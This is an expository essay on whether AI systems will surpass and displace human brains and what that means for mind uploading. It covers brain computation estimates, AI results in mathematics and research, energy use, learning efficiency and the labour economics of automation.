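# Whether artificial systems will outcompete biological intelligence, and what that would mean for human uploading

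## Brains, machines and the idea of uploading

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for copying a person's brain into a computer in such detail that the computer goes on thinking, remembering and behaving as that person would. Nobody has done it for a human, or done it faithfully for any animal. Since the 1980s its best-known advocates have tied it to a forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake human brains and that people will have to move into machines to keep up. Several of them also hoped to escape death by uploading. Their argument needed both technologies to advance, but by December 2026 AI has progressed a great deal and uploading has not.

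### The brain in numbers

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branching fibres (dendrites) and sends its own along another fibre (the axon). The outgoing signal is a spike, or action potential, a brief electrical pulse that either happens or doesn't. Engineers who want to build brain-like chips therefore treat spikes as effectively digital, as in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*. Most neurons are quiet most of the time. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives rough averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second, or about 350,000 a day at the upper end.

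A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases chemicals that push the next neuron towards firing or away from it. The strength of this push varies between synapses and changes with experience, and neuroscientists think that much of what a person has learned is stored in those differences. So a synapse both passes on signals and stores information, as *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* notes in its opening lines.

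The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study that counted cells in the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024) reexamined that study in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. With so small a sample, the average for men could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count Goriely could find, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The 86 billion figure is fine as an order of magnitude, but not as a precise count.

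The brain has far more synapses than neurons. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports about 100 trillion spines (the tiny bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit) in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, which means an average of about 6,000 spines per neuron. A single large cell can form around 30,000 synapses.

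The brain runs on very little power. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives the standard figure of 20 watts and adds that the reason for such efficiency is still unclear. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a lower estimate, about 15 watts for a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres. Both figures are below what many laptops draw. Even so, the brain uses about 20% of an adult's energy, though it makes up only about 2% of body weight. Concentrating takes little extra energy. According to *The restless brain*, a change in what the brain is doing often adds less than 5% to its resting energy use.

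### What today's AI systems are

The leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Developers train the network by running it on huge amounts of text, images and other data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the system.

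The word "neural" applies only loosely to artificial neural networks. Their weights don't come from brain scans, and their units are drastically simpler than living cells. A conventional computer also keeps its memory apart from its processors, and moving data between them takes most of the energy. By the figures in *Neuromorphic engineering*, fetching one byte from off-chip memory takes a thousand times as much energy as an addition. Brains have wiring constraints too, but they don't have to fetch memories from a separate chip. The transformer, the design behind most language models, also compares every chunk of text with every other chunk, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, as *Beyond scaling* explains.

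A machine's advantage is that its weights are a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, run a thousand copies at once, and give all of them whatever one has learned. In Scientific American's *Merging of mind and machine*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil points out that a person who learns French can't download it into a friend, because that knowledge consists of intricate patterns of connections among brain cells, and nobody has a quick way to move them. Uploading is roughly the proposal to turn those patterns into a file too.

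### Uploading in three steps

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divides uploading into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model.

In the method of uploading that many people expect to come first, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals or cold, cut it into extremely thin slices, and image every slice with a microscope strong enough to show single synapses. This destroys the original brain. Software then aligns the images, traces each fibre through the stack, finds the synapses, and estimates the parameters that govern how each cell and connection responds. A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated or robotic body that gives it sensory input and a way to move. The intended result is an emulation, which reproduces the brain's inner workings as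 well as its outward behaviour.

Under the proposal, nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, should be enough for thought to emerge in the model as it does in the head. They concede that the builders would need some understanding, if only to know which data matter and to tell whether the model works.

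The outline has held up, with one important change: the plan now begins with recording from a living animal's brain instead of with a preserved brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the core capabilities as recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation with a body. Recording has moved to the front of the list because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how they behave.

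In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses slicing alongside two other theoretical methods. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons one at a time and then replace them. In nondestructive uploading, a future device scans a living brain and leaves it intact. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that gradual replacement will come first, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain and connect to it at the same time.

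### From Bernal to the 2008 roadmap

The idea of uploading is older than the electronic computer. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing worn-out brain cells with synthetic ones, without a break in consciousness, and gaining "a practical eternity of existence". Science fiction later took up the idea. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores the inhabitants' minds and repeatedly puts them into new bodies.

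Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made uploading sound like engineering. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) retells the best-known scene from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, scans the top layer of the brain, and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch from the living tissue to the program, and repeats the test until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and moves on to the next. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. The patient can now speed up their thinking a thousandfold, make copies of themselves, and keep a backup in case of accidents.

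Moravec also estimated when machines could match a brain, starting from the retina. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each updated about ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to compute each update, or a billion instructions a second in total. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion (10¹³) instructions a second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. On that trend, a supercomputer would match the brain a little after 2009, and a personal computer would do so around 2029.

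Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (2000), written for Psychology Today. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match this by 2020, and that by 2030 people would have the means to scan a brain and re-create its design. He thought the scanning would probably be done by billions of blood-cell-sized robots moving through the brain's capillaries, but no such robots exist as of December 2026.

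These estimates are open to some doubt. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a figure of at least 10¹⁷ operations a second, but warns against taking the analogy literally, so the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. Computing power was also never the main thing missing. One brain model that Sandberg and Bostrom tabulate, from 2006, had just 10,000 neurons, yet it ran on a machine with a peak speed of about 22 trillion operations a second, twice what Moravec thought a whole human brain needed.

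Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It is much more sober than anything before it, although the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had made a careful start in 1989 with a technical report that put a full analysis of the human brain's wiring "only a few decades away". Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions that could make the project fail if they are wrong. They also define levels of success, from a bare inventory of parts up to an emulation of one particular brain with most of its memories and skills, and they mostly set aside consciousness and identity. In the introduction, they wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal that extrapolating current technology might reach, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far off success was in artificial intelligence. Both claims were reasonable in 2008, but artificial intelligence has since advanced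 much faster than emulation.

### Why the two forecasts go together

Chalmers writes that "if we are to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems", people will "probably" have to give up the biological core altogether "in the long run". Moravec is less cautious in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, which presents mind transfer as "a solution to the annoying certainty" that machines will overtake people in every area.

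The argument for uploading works mostly by ruling out other ways for people to keep up if machines get far ahead. One alternative is to breed or engineer better brains. Moravec thought this would not be enough, because the brains would still consist of protein and neurons, and a neuron switches less than a thousand times a second, while even the computer parts of 1989 managed billions. He called a genetically engineered superhuman "a second-rate kind of robot". Another alternative is to surgically move the brain into a robot body, but that would overcome the body's limits and leave the person's intelligence unchanged. The remaining option is to move the mind out of the brain.

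Kurzweil prefers to describe a merger, in which people get implants first and live as software later, but his version depends on the same race with AI, and his predicted order of events has reversed. *Reinventing humanity* (2006), written for The Futurist, predicted that tiny robots would join minds to machines around 2030, before AI began to surpass human intelligence at the end of that decade. The publisher's summary of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, puts AI ahead by the end of the 2020s and has brains connected directly to it by 2045. AI may therefore be ahead for about fifteen years before people can join it, though 2045 is a latest date.

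Several things must be true for uploading to rescue anyone. One is that machines surpass brains, meaning that they do better than people at given tasks. This part of the forecast has gained support. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that over five years expert forecasts for AI able to do most economically valuable work have moved from mid-century towards the near term. Another is that machines displace people by taking over the work, resources and influence that humans now hold, which may not happen even if machines perform better. AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose answers Sarma and colleagues cite, gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI has since advanced fast enough to make both dates look outdated, but the 69-year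 gap between them is still a reason to treat surpassing people and displacing them as separate questions.

Uploading also requires the ability to copy a human brain, a neuroscience problem that success with language models does not solve by itself. If advanced AI arrives decades before uploading, uploads will enter a competition that has already been decided, unless the AI does the missing neuroscience and makes uploading possible sooner.

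Even a perfect copy might not benefit the person being uploaded. Moravec did not see this as a problem, because he held that a person is a pattern, that the pattern survives, and that "the rest is mere jelly". Chalmers asks whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person or only a digital twin of someone who has died. He thinks a good enough upload would be conscious and leans towards thinking that he would survive the process, but he writes that he would hesitate before going through with it.

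## Whether artificial systems surpass biological brains in ability

Machines could surpass brains by doing better than people at a particular task or at nearly every task, by using less energy for the same work, or by learning more from each example. People who argue about whether AI has overtaken the brain often switch between these meanings, and the answer in December 2026 depends on which one they use. Machines beat the best people at some very hard tasks. For example, they have proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Nobody has shown that machines do better at nearly everything, and the evidence is weakest for physical work. The brain draws much less power than the hardware behind a leading AI system, though the gap in energy per finished task may be smaller. Brains also seem far better at learning from few examples.

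None of these answers settles the others. A lorry burns far more energy than a horse, and it still pulls more.

### The physical argument

The general case for machines starts from hardware rather than any particular AI system. Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, drew up the standard list of digital advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces it. The hardware advantages he lists are faster parts, faster communication between them, more of them, more storage, and better reliability, lifespan and sensors. The software advantages are easy editing, easy copying, copies that share goals, shared memory, and entirely new modules and algorithms. The argument relies mainly on five premises: speed, size, copying, pooling and redesign.

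Moravec had already criticized neurons for being slow. Bostrom puts the gap at a factor of ten million, since neurons spike at most 200 times a second and a microprocessor ticks 2 billion times. But the brain's hundreds of trillions of synapses all work at once. A chip has far fewer arithmetic units, so it computes a large network one part after another and uses much of its speed to make up for the missing parallelism. We therefore shouldn't expect an artificial mind to think ten million times faster. The weaker claim that engineers can often speed up an artificial system by adding hardware, which a person can't do with a brain, still holds.

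How large a system can usefully be depends partly on how fast signals travel through it. The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. Suppose any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds. The system can then be at most 60 centimetres across if its signals travel at axon speed, or 1,500 kilometres if they travel at the speed of light. So brains couldn't grow much larger without becoming slow, even if skulls had room for them, whereas a data centre can fill a building. But more hardware doesn't guarantee more ability. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, a region that mainly coordinates movement.

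Artificial and biological systems differ most in how readily what they learn can be copied. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explains why by contrasting ordinary digital computing with "mortal computation". Chip makers take great care to make every chip of a given type behave identically, so that a program gives the same result on all of them. This uses energy, because the circuits have to produce an unambiguous 0 or 1 every time. An engineer could instead use cheap, low-power analogue parts, each slightly different, and let the learning process adapt to the differences. But the connection strengths that such a device learned would work only in that device, so the knowledge would be lost when the device failed.

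Brains are mortal computers in this sense, because no two have the same neurons or wiring. They can pass on what they know only by teaching, in which the student watches what the teacher does and adjusts until the results match. Hinton points out that this conveys little information, perhaps a hundred bits per sentence. Copies of a digital network can pool their learning directly. A thousand copies can each study different data and work out how their weights should change, then all apply the average of the changes. After each round, every copy has learned from what all the others saw, and the exchange involves as many numbers as the network has weights. This is already standard practice for training large models, but deployed copies with fixed weights don't automatically learn from one another.

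The last premise concerns redesign. Developers can change a network's structure, training data or training method and have a new version within months, while the human brain has barely changed in tens of thousands of years. This editing is crude, since developers rarely know what a given weight does and mostly improve a model by training it again. People also improve through schooling and better tools, but much more slowly, as the test results below show.

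Hinton had long assumed that making AI more like the brain would improve it, but he told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had changed his mind. Language models at the time had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 could supply far more facts than any one person knows, and he thought it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. He considered the brain more energy-efficient but thought machines were better at sharing knowledge.

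### How much computing a brain does

Whether artificial systems can match the brain depends partly on whether anyone can build enough computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, investigated how much is needed for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods of estimation. He concluded that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

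The main way to reach that figure is to count signals. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, there are 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to capture what matters about each event, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and 10¹⁵ is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, as Moravec did with the retina, and scales the program's computation up to the whole brain. A third considers how much information moves around inside the brain. The last uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases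 at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can do in a second. Carlsmith put the probability that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ operations a second at less than 10%.

The signal count alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of 10,000, mostly because nobody knows how much of a neuron's internal chemistry matters for thinking. If slow chemical changes in synapses or local electrical activity in dendrites contribute much of the brain's computation, 100 operations per event could be far too few. The estimate is also for matching the brain's performance by any method, as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without modelling the grandmaster's neurons. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own processes and may need much more computation.

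The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision neural networks commonly use. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip has had enough raw computing power to match a human brain for about four years. No program in 2022 could match a person while running on one chip, so either the estimate is too low or the software was missing. Either way, it is now hard to argue that machines lack the computing power, because developers can combine many thousands of these chips.

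### Evidence from mathematics

The clearest evidence that artificial systems surpass biological brains comes from mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Alpöge got the company's models to produce it. When someone asked Aaronson, a computer scientist, the evening before the release whether such a proof was still several years away, he advised against being sure, since AI had already proved a weaker result about the same problem.

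The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. The checks covered the ways such a proof could mislead. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical output. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier lookalike. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, then accepted the whole proof, and two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one.

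Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was therefore joint work, though no mathematician had managed it without Claude.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These counts don't support the idea that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of brute search.

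The failure rate is easier to see in OpenAI's release of October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI classed 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, and 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal for work at the frontier. A success rate of 9% is not poor for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, and each published result took the model about three hours of computing on average.

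djbinder calls the systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and that wording is about right. It covers less than the whole of mathematics, which also includes inventing theories, deciding which conjectures deserve attention, and explaining why a result is true. (The Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to people explaining the ideas in the Riemann proof.) Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a program can check the answer. A developer can train a model on endless attempts without paying anybody to mark them. Most work isn't like that.

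### Evidence from research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the messier work of deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight open-ended problems in AI development cover topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The details were kept secret so that solutions couldn't leak into any model's training. The model being tested describes each experiment in words but writes no experimental code. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment on a single H100 GPU and reports back. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

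For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had relevant experience and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each researcher to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The researchers then worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two people attempted each problem and only the best attempt counted, which set a higher standard than the average expert's performance.

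The main measure is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs,

with both measured at the score where the weaker of the two finished. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, managed 0.03. The best multiplier has therefore risen about 85-fold in little more than three years, which is what the redesign premise looks like in practice. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in wages.

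The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and the results vary widely between them. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but their best answers have improved more slowly. The headline multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result, regardless of time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

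TasteVal's problems come with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0, an earlier model, dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the comparison is harsh because the experts had been able to see the score. Still, we would expect a drop like this if models rely on clear feedback. The models also handled noise worse than good researchers do. The strongest people first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

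Critics often say that models only recombine known ideas, and on TasteVal they did. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% followed standard recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much. The result is weak evidence about whether people are more original than models.

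TasteVal also supplies the problem, and models look weakest at choosing problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers and 50% for chance. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature as of 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

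*TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* score a model by its agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them. They can show that models don't yet choose as researchers do, but not that the researchers choose better. The political science result is harder to dismiss, because the same models did win on study design there. For now, the claim that machines do better at nearly all intellectual work goes beyond the evidence, though the gap has been closing fast.

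### Energy

People who argue that the brain is still superior usually cite its power consumption of 20 watts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, the brain does the same computing with a thirty-fifth of the power. This ratio is as uncertain as his estimate. The brain is 3,500 times as efficient as the chip if it does 10¹⁷ operations a second, but the chip is already about three times as efficient as the brain if the brain does 10¹³.

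Measuring energy per finished task avoids the problem of counting operations, and by this measure the brain's lead looks less secure. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing behind each of OpenAI's published results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At $2.50 an hour, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100, that buys 40 to 400 chip hours, which use 28 to 280 kilowatt-hours. A brain would use that much energy in two to nineteen months. Including failed attempts may make the machine's energy use per result ten times higher, but mathematicians fail too, and their bodies and offices also use energy. This estimate is crude because it leaves out cooling and OpenAI's real costs are unknown, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume the brain uses less energy per theorem just because it uses less power.

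Training a model takes energy beyond what it uses when it runs. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. That is some 370 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours or so that a brain uses in its first twenty years, and later models have needed far more. But a trained model can be copied to any number of machines, while twenty years of upbringing produces one educated adult. Each copy's share of the training energy falls as more copies do useful work.

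### Learning from little

An English-speaking child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a 2023 competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150,000 times as much text.

Part of the brain's apparent advantage in learning from less data comes from counting only words, which leaves out what a child learns by seeing, touching, acting and being corrected by attentive people. Hinton also argues that it is unfair to compare an untrained network with an experienced person, because a network that already knows a lot picks up new tasks quickly. TasteVal gives this some support, since Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the experimenting. But Opus 5.5 had first trained on more text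 than any expert could read in many lifetimes, so the brain still learns from far less data when all earlier learning is counted.

The reason for the brain's advantage is unsettled. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, offers a guess in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI developers usually train a network towards a mathematically simple goal, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution instead gave the brain many specific goals, which differ between regions and switch on at different ages. A child would then in effect follow a built-in curriculum.

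That raises a puzzle, because genes can't encode in advance what a person will meet in life. Marblestone borrows an answer from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, have crude inborn reactions, like flinching when something small and dark skitters towards the body. Other parts learn to predict those reactions a moment in advance, using what the person has learned. Before long, the words "there's a spider on your back" also trigger the alarm, although no gene encodes the word "spider". Fear, shame and the wish for friends could become attached to new things in the same way.

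The idea fits the size of the genome. Three billion letters of DNA hold about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 100 trillion synapses but enough for some rules about what to want and when. Marblestone calls it a hunch, however, and admits that it's hard to name the next experiment. Developers also no longer train models only to predict words. They now reward them for correct answers and completed tasks. If Marblestone is right, engineers could write the missing reward functions into a machine once neuroscientists had worked them out. His view would explain why brains learn so efficiently, but it doesn't imply a limit on what machines can do.

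Brains also keep learning as they work, whereas a typical model's weights stay fixed after training. If developers simply keep training a network on new material, it tends to lose some of what it learned before. For now, a model relies on notes and on whatever fits into the text it is working on. Newer models get further this way. In TasteVal, 43% of runs by Fable 5.1 were still improving their solution after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% for GPT-5, a 2025 model. But this is learning within one project, and forgetting each project once it ends would be a handicap in a job that lasts years. On the other hand, a new version of a model can learn from the work of all the old copies at once, provided that the developer has collected it.

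### Bodily skill

All the tests above involve work that a person could do at a keyboard. Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers found adult reasoning easier than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and algebra for hardly any time. A more practical reason is that the internet is full of text but has no comparable record of what muscles do. Robots can also practise faster than real time only in simulation, and simulators model friction and soft materials poorly.

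Driving shows that machines can surpass people at a single skill. A 2025 study by the robotaxi company Waymo (Kusano et al.) compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver against human crash rates in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. But Waymo's software learned far more slowly than people do. It had practised over billions of simulated miles, while a teenager learns to drive in some tens of hours. Driving is also a narrow skill, with one vehicle, two pedals and a steering wheel. A plumber's work is more varied, and can involve reaching behind an unfamiliar boiler, feeling for a seized nut and judging how hard to turn it without breaking the pipe.

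## Whether being surpassed means being displaced

Machines can surpass people at a job without displacing them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't operate. Machines can also displace people they haven't surpassed. Automated phone menus have replaced many receptionists because the menus are cheaper, although few callers prefer them.

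The displacement argument therefore needs more than the claim that AI is better. It has four premises:

1. AI can substitute for people in nearly all work.
2. Using AI costs less than people need to live on.
3. Resources go to whoever competes best, so anyone who sticks with human workers loses out.
4. No institution prevents this.

The premises about substitution and cost concern technology and prices. The ones about competition and institutions are predictions about what people will do, and they are easier to doubt.

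### Whether AI can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) states the substitution premise that some finite amount of computing can do each kind of work, with robots where the work is physical. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI). The premise isn't true yet, least of all for physical jobs. Even where a machine could do the work, using it may still cost too much to be worthwhile.

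Physical work may be an exception. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds separate costs for mental and physical tasks to Restrepo's model, and finds that people can keep a share of national income even if computing grows forever, provided that some physical tasks remain too expensive to automate. They might not, since robots could become cheap too. And if office workers lost their jobs and retrained as plumbers, plumbers' wages would fall.

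*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a stronger case that human work will keep its value. It argues that AI makes work cheap to do but leaves it expensive to check, so growth will depend on people who can decide what they want, verify the results and accept liability when something goes wrong. The paper concludes that people "will indeed be missed", a direct reply to Restrepo's title. Checking is a bottleneck in much professional work today. But the Riemann proof shows that machines can also check work when the standard of correctness is exact, and a few people might verify a great deal. Liability is harder to automate because courts want somebody to hold responsible, though a change in the law could remove that protection.

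Some jobs may also need to be done by a human. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system as skilled as the world's best therapists were tireless and always available. Perhaps no one would insist on a human for treatment. Concerts are a better example of work that needs a human, since people still pay to hear musicians live even though a recording is cheaper and has fewer wrong notes.

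### What sets a wage once machines can do the job

Economists have long argued that a worse worker can still have useful work to do when a better one is available. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The gains depend on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least of other things by doing a particular job.

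Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 20 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer two letters. The AI is better at both. But in the time it takes to answer one letter, the AI could draft five contracts, while the person could draft only half of one. If they trade one contract for one letter, the person can spend the hour answering two letters and get two contracts in return, twice what they could have drafted themselves. The AI's owner gives up two contracts to have two letters answered, instead of the ten the AI could have drafted in the time it would take to answer them.

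Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the popular version of this argument, in which AI systems are to people as people are to ants. Even then, AI systems might benefit from trading with people, because the AI systems' time has other uses.

The catch is that the argument depends on the AI's hours being limited. A country can't copy its workforce, but the owner of an AI system can rent another chip. If an hour of computing costs $2 and answers 20 letters, it does ten hours of human work, so no employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than $0.20 an hour to answer letters. In general:

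highest wage for a task = price of an hour of computing ÷ hours of human work it does.

Now suppose computing is scarce, and firms that need contracts bid its price up to $200 an hour. The wage cap for letters rises to $20, even though the AI and the person are both exactly as good as before. Comparative advantage still determines which job people should take, but how much that job can pay depends on how scarce computing is.

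Nobody can yet fill in this formula for most real jobs, but the earlier estimates suggest how widely the cap could vary. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, a single H100 chip with the necessary software could do a person's thinking, which would put the cap at about $2.50 an hour. If the brain does 10¹⁷ operations a second, the job would take a hundred chips and the cap would be $250 an hour. Software that does the job without imitating a brain might need far less computing than either estimate implies.

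### Restrepo's model of the whole economy

Restrepo, who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, works out what this implies for wages and growth. In his model,

work done = human labour + computing used ÷ α,

where α is the amount of computing that replaces one unit of human labour in that kind of work. Every α eventually becomes finite, and the supply of computing grows without limit.

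He then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so its price rises without limit if the economy doesn't get more of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows.

In the long run machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, which seems to contradict Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Suppose only people did one kind of bottleneck work, such as logistics. Because the number of people is fixed, the amount of logistics would be fixed too, while machines produced more and more of everything else. Before long it would become profitable to move some computing into logistics. A worker's labor there would then be worth exactly as much as the computing it saves.

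Some supplementary work stays with people because the computing needed to replace them would cost more than their wages, so this work can't provide rising wages. That makes the finding less reassuring than it sounds in Fortune (2026), which reported that most jobs aren't important enough to automate.

Output ends up growing at the same rate as computing, while wages level off. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, labour's share of national income can't exceed

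human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing),

which falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, with 10⁵⁴ as a possible long-run limit. Eight billion brains at Carlsmith's central estimate come to 8 × 10²⁴, or 8,000 times the present machine total. By that measure the collapse of labour's share is still a long way off. It would come much sooner if software could do people's jobs with less computing than their brains use.

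Total wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If the share drops from 60% to 5% while output grows twentyfold, for example, total wages rise by two-thirds. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, as long as computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the proof, a small group of workers moves to a hypothetical zone without AGI, where they produce what they used to earn. In a competitive market everyone is already where they add the most, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least their old wages in the economy with AGI.

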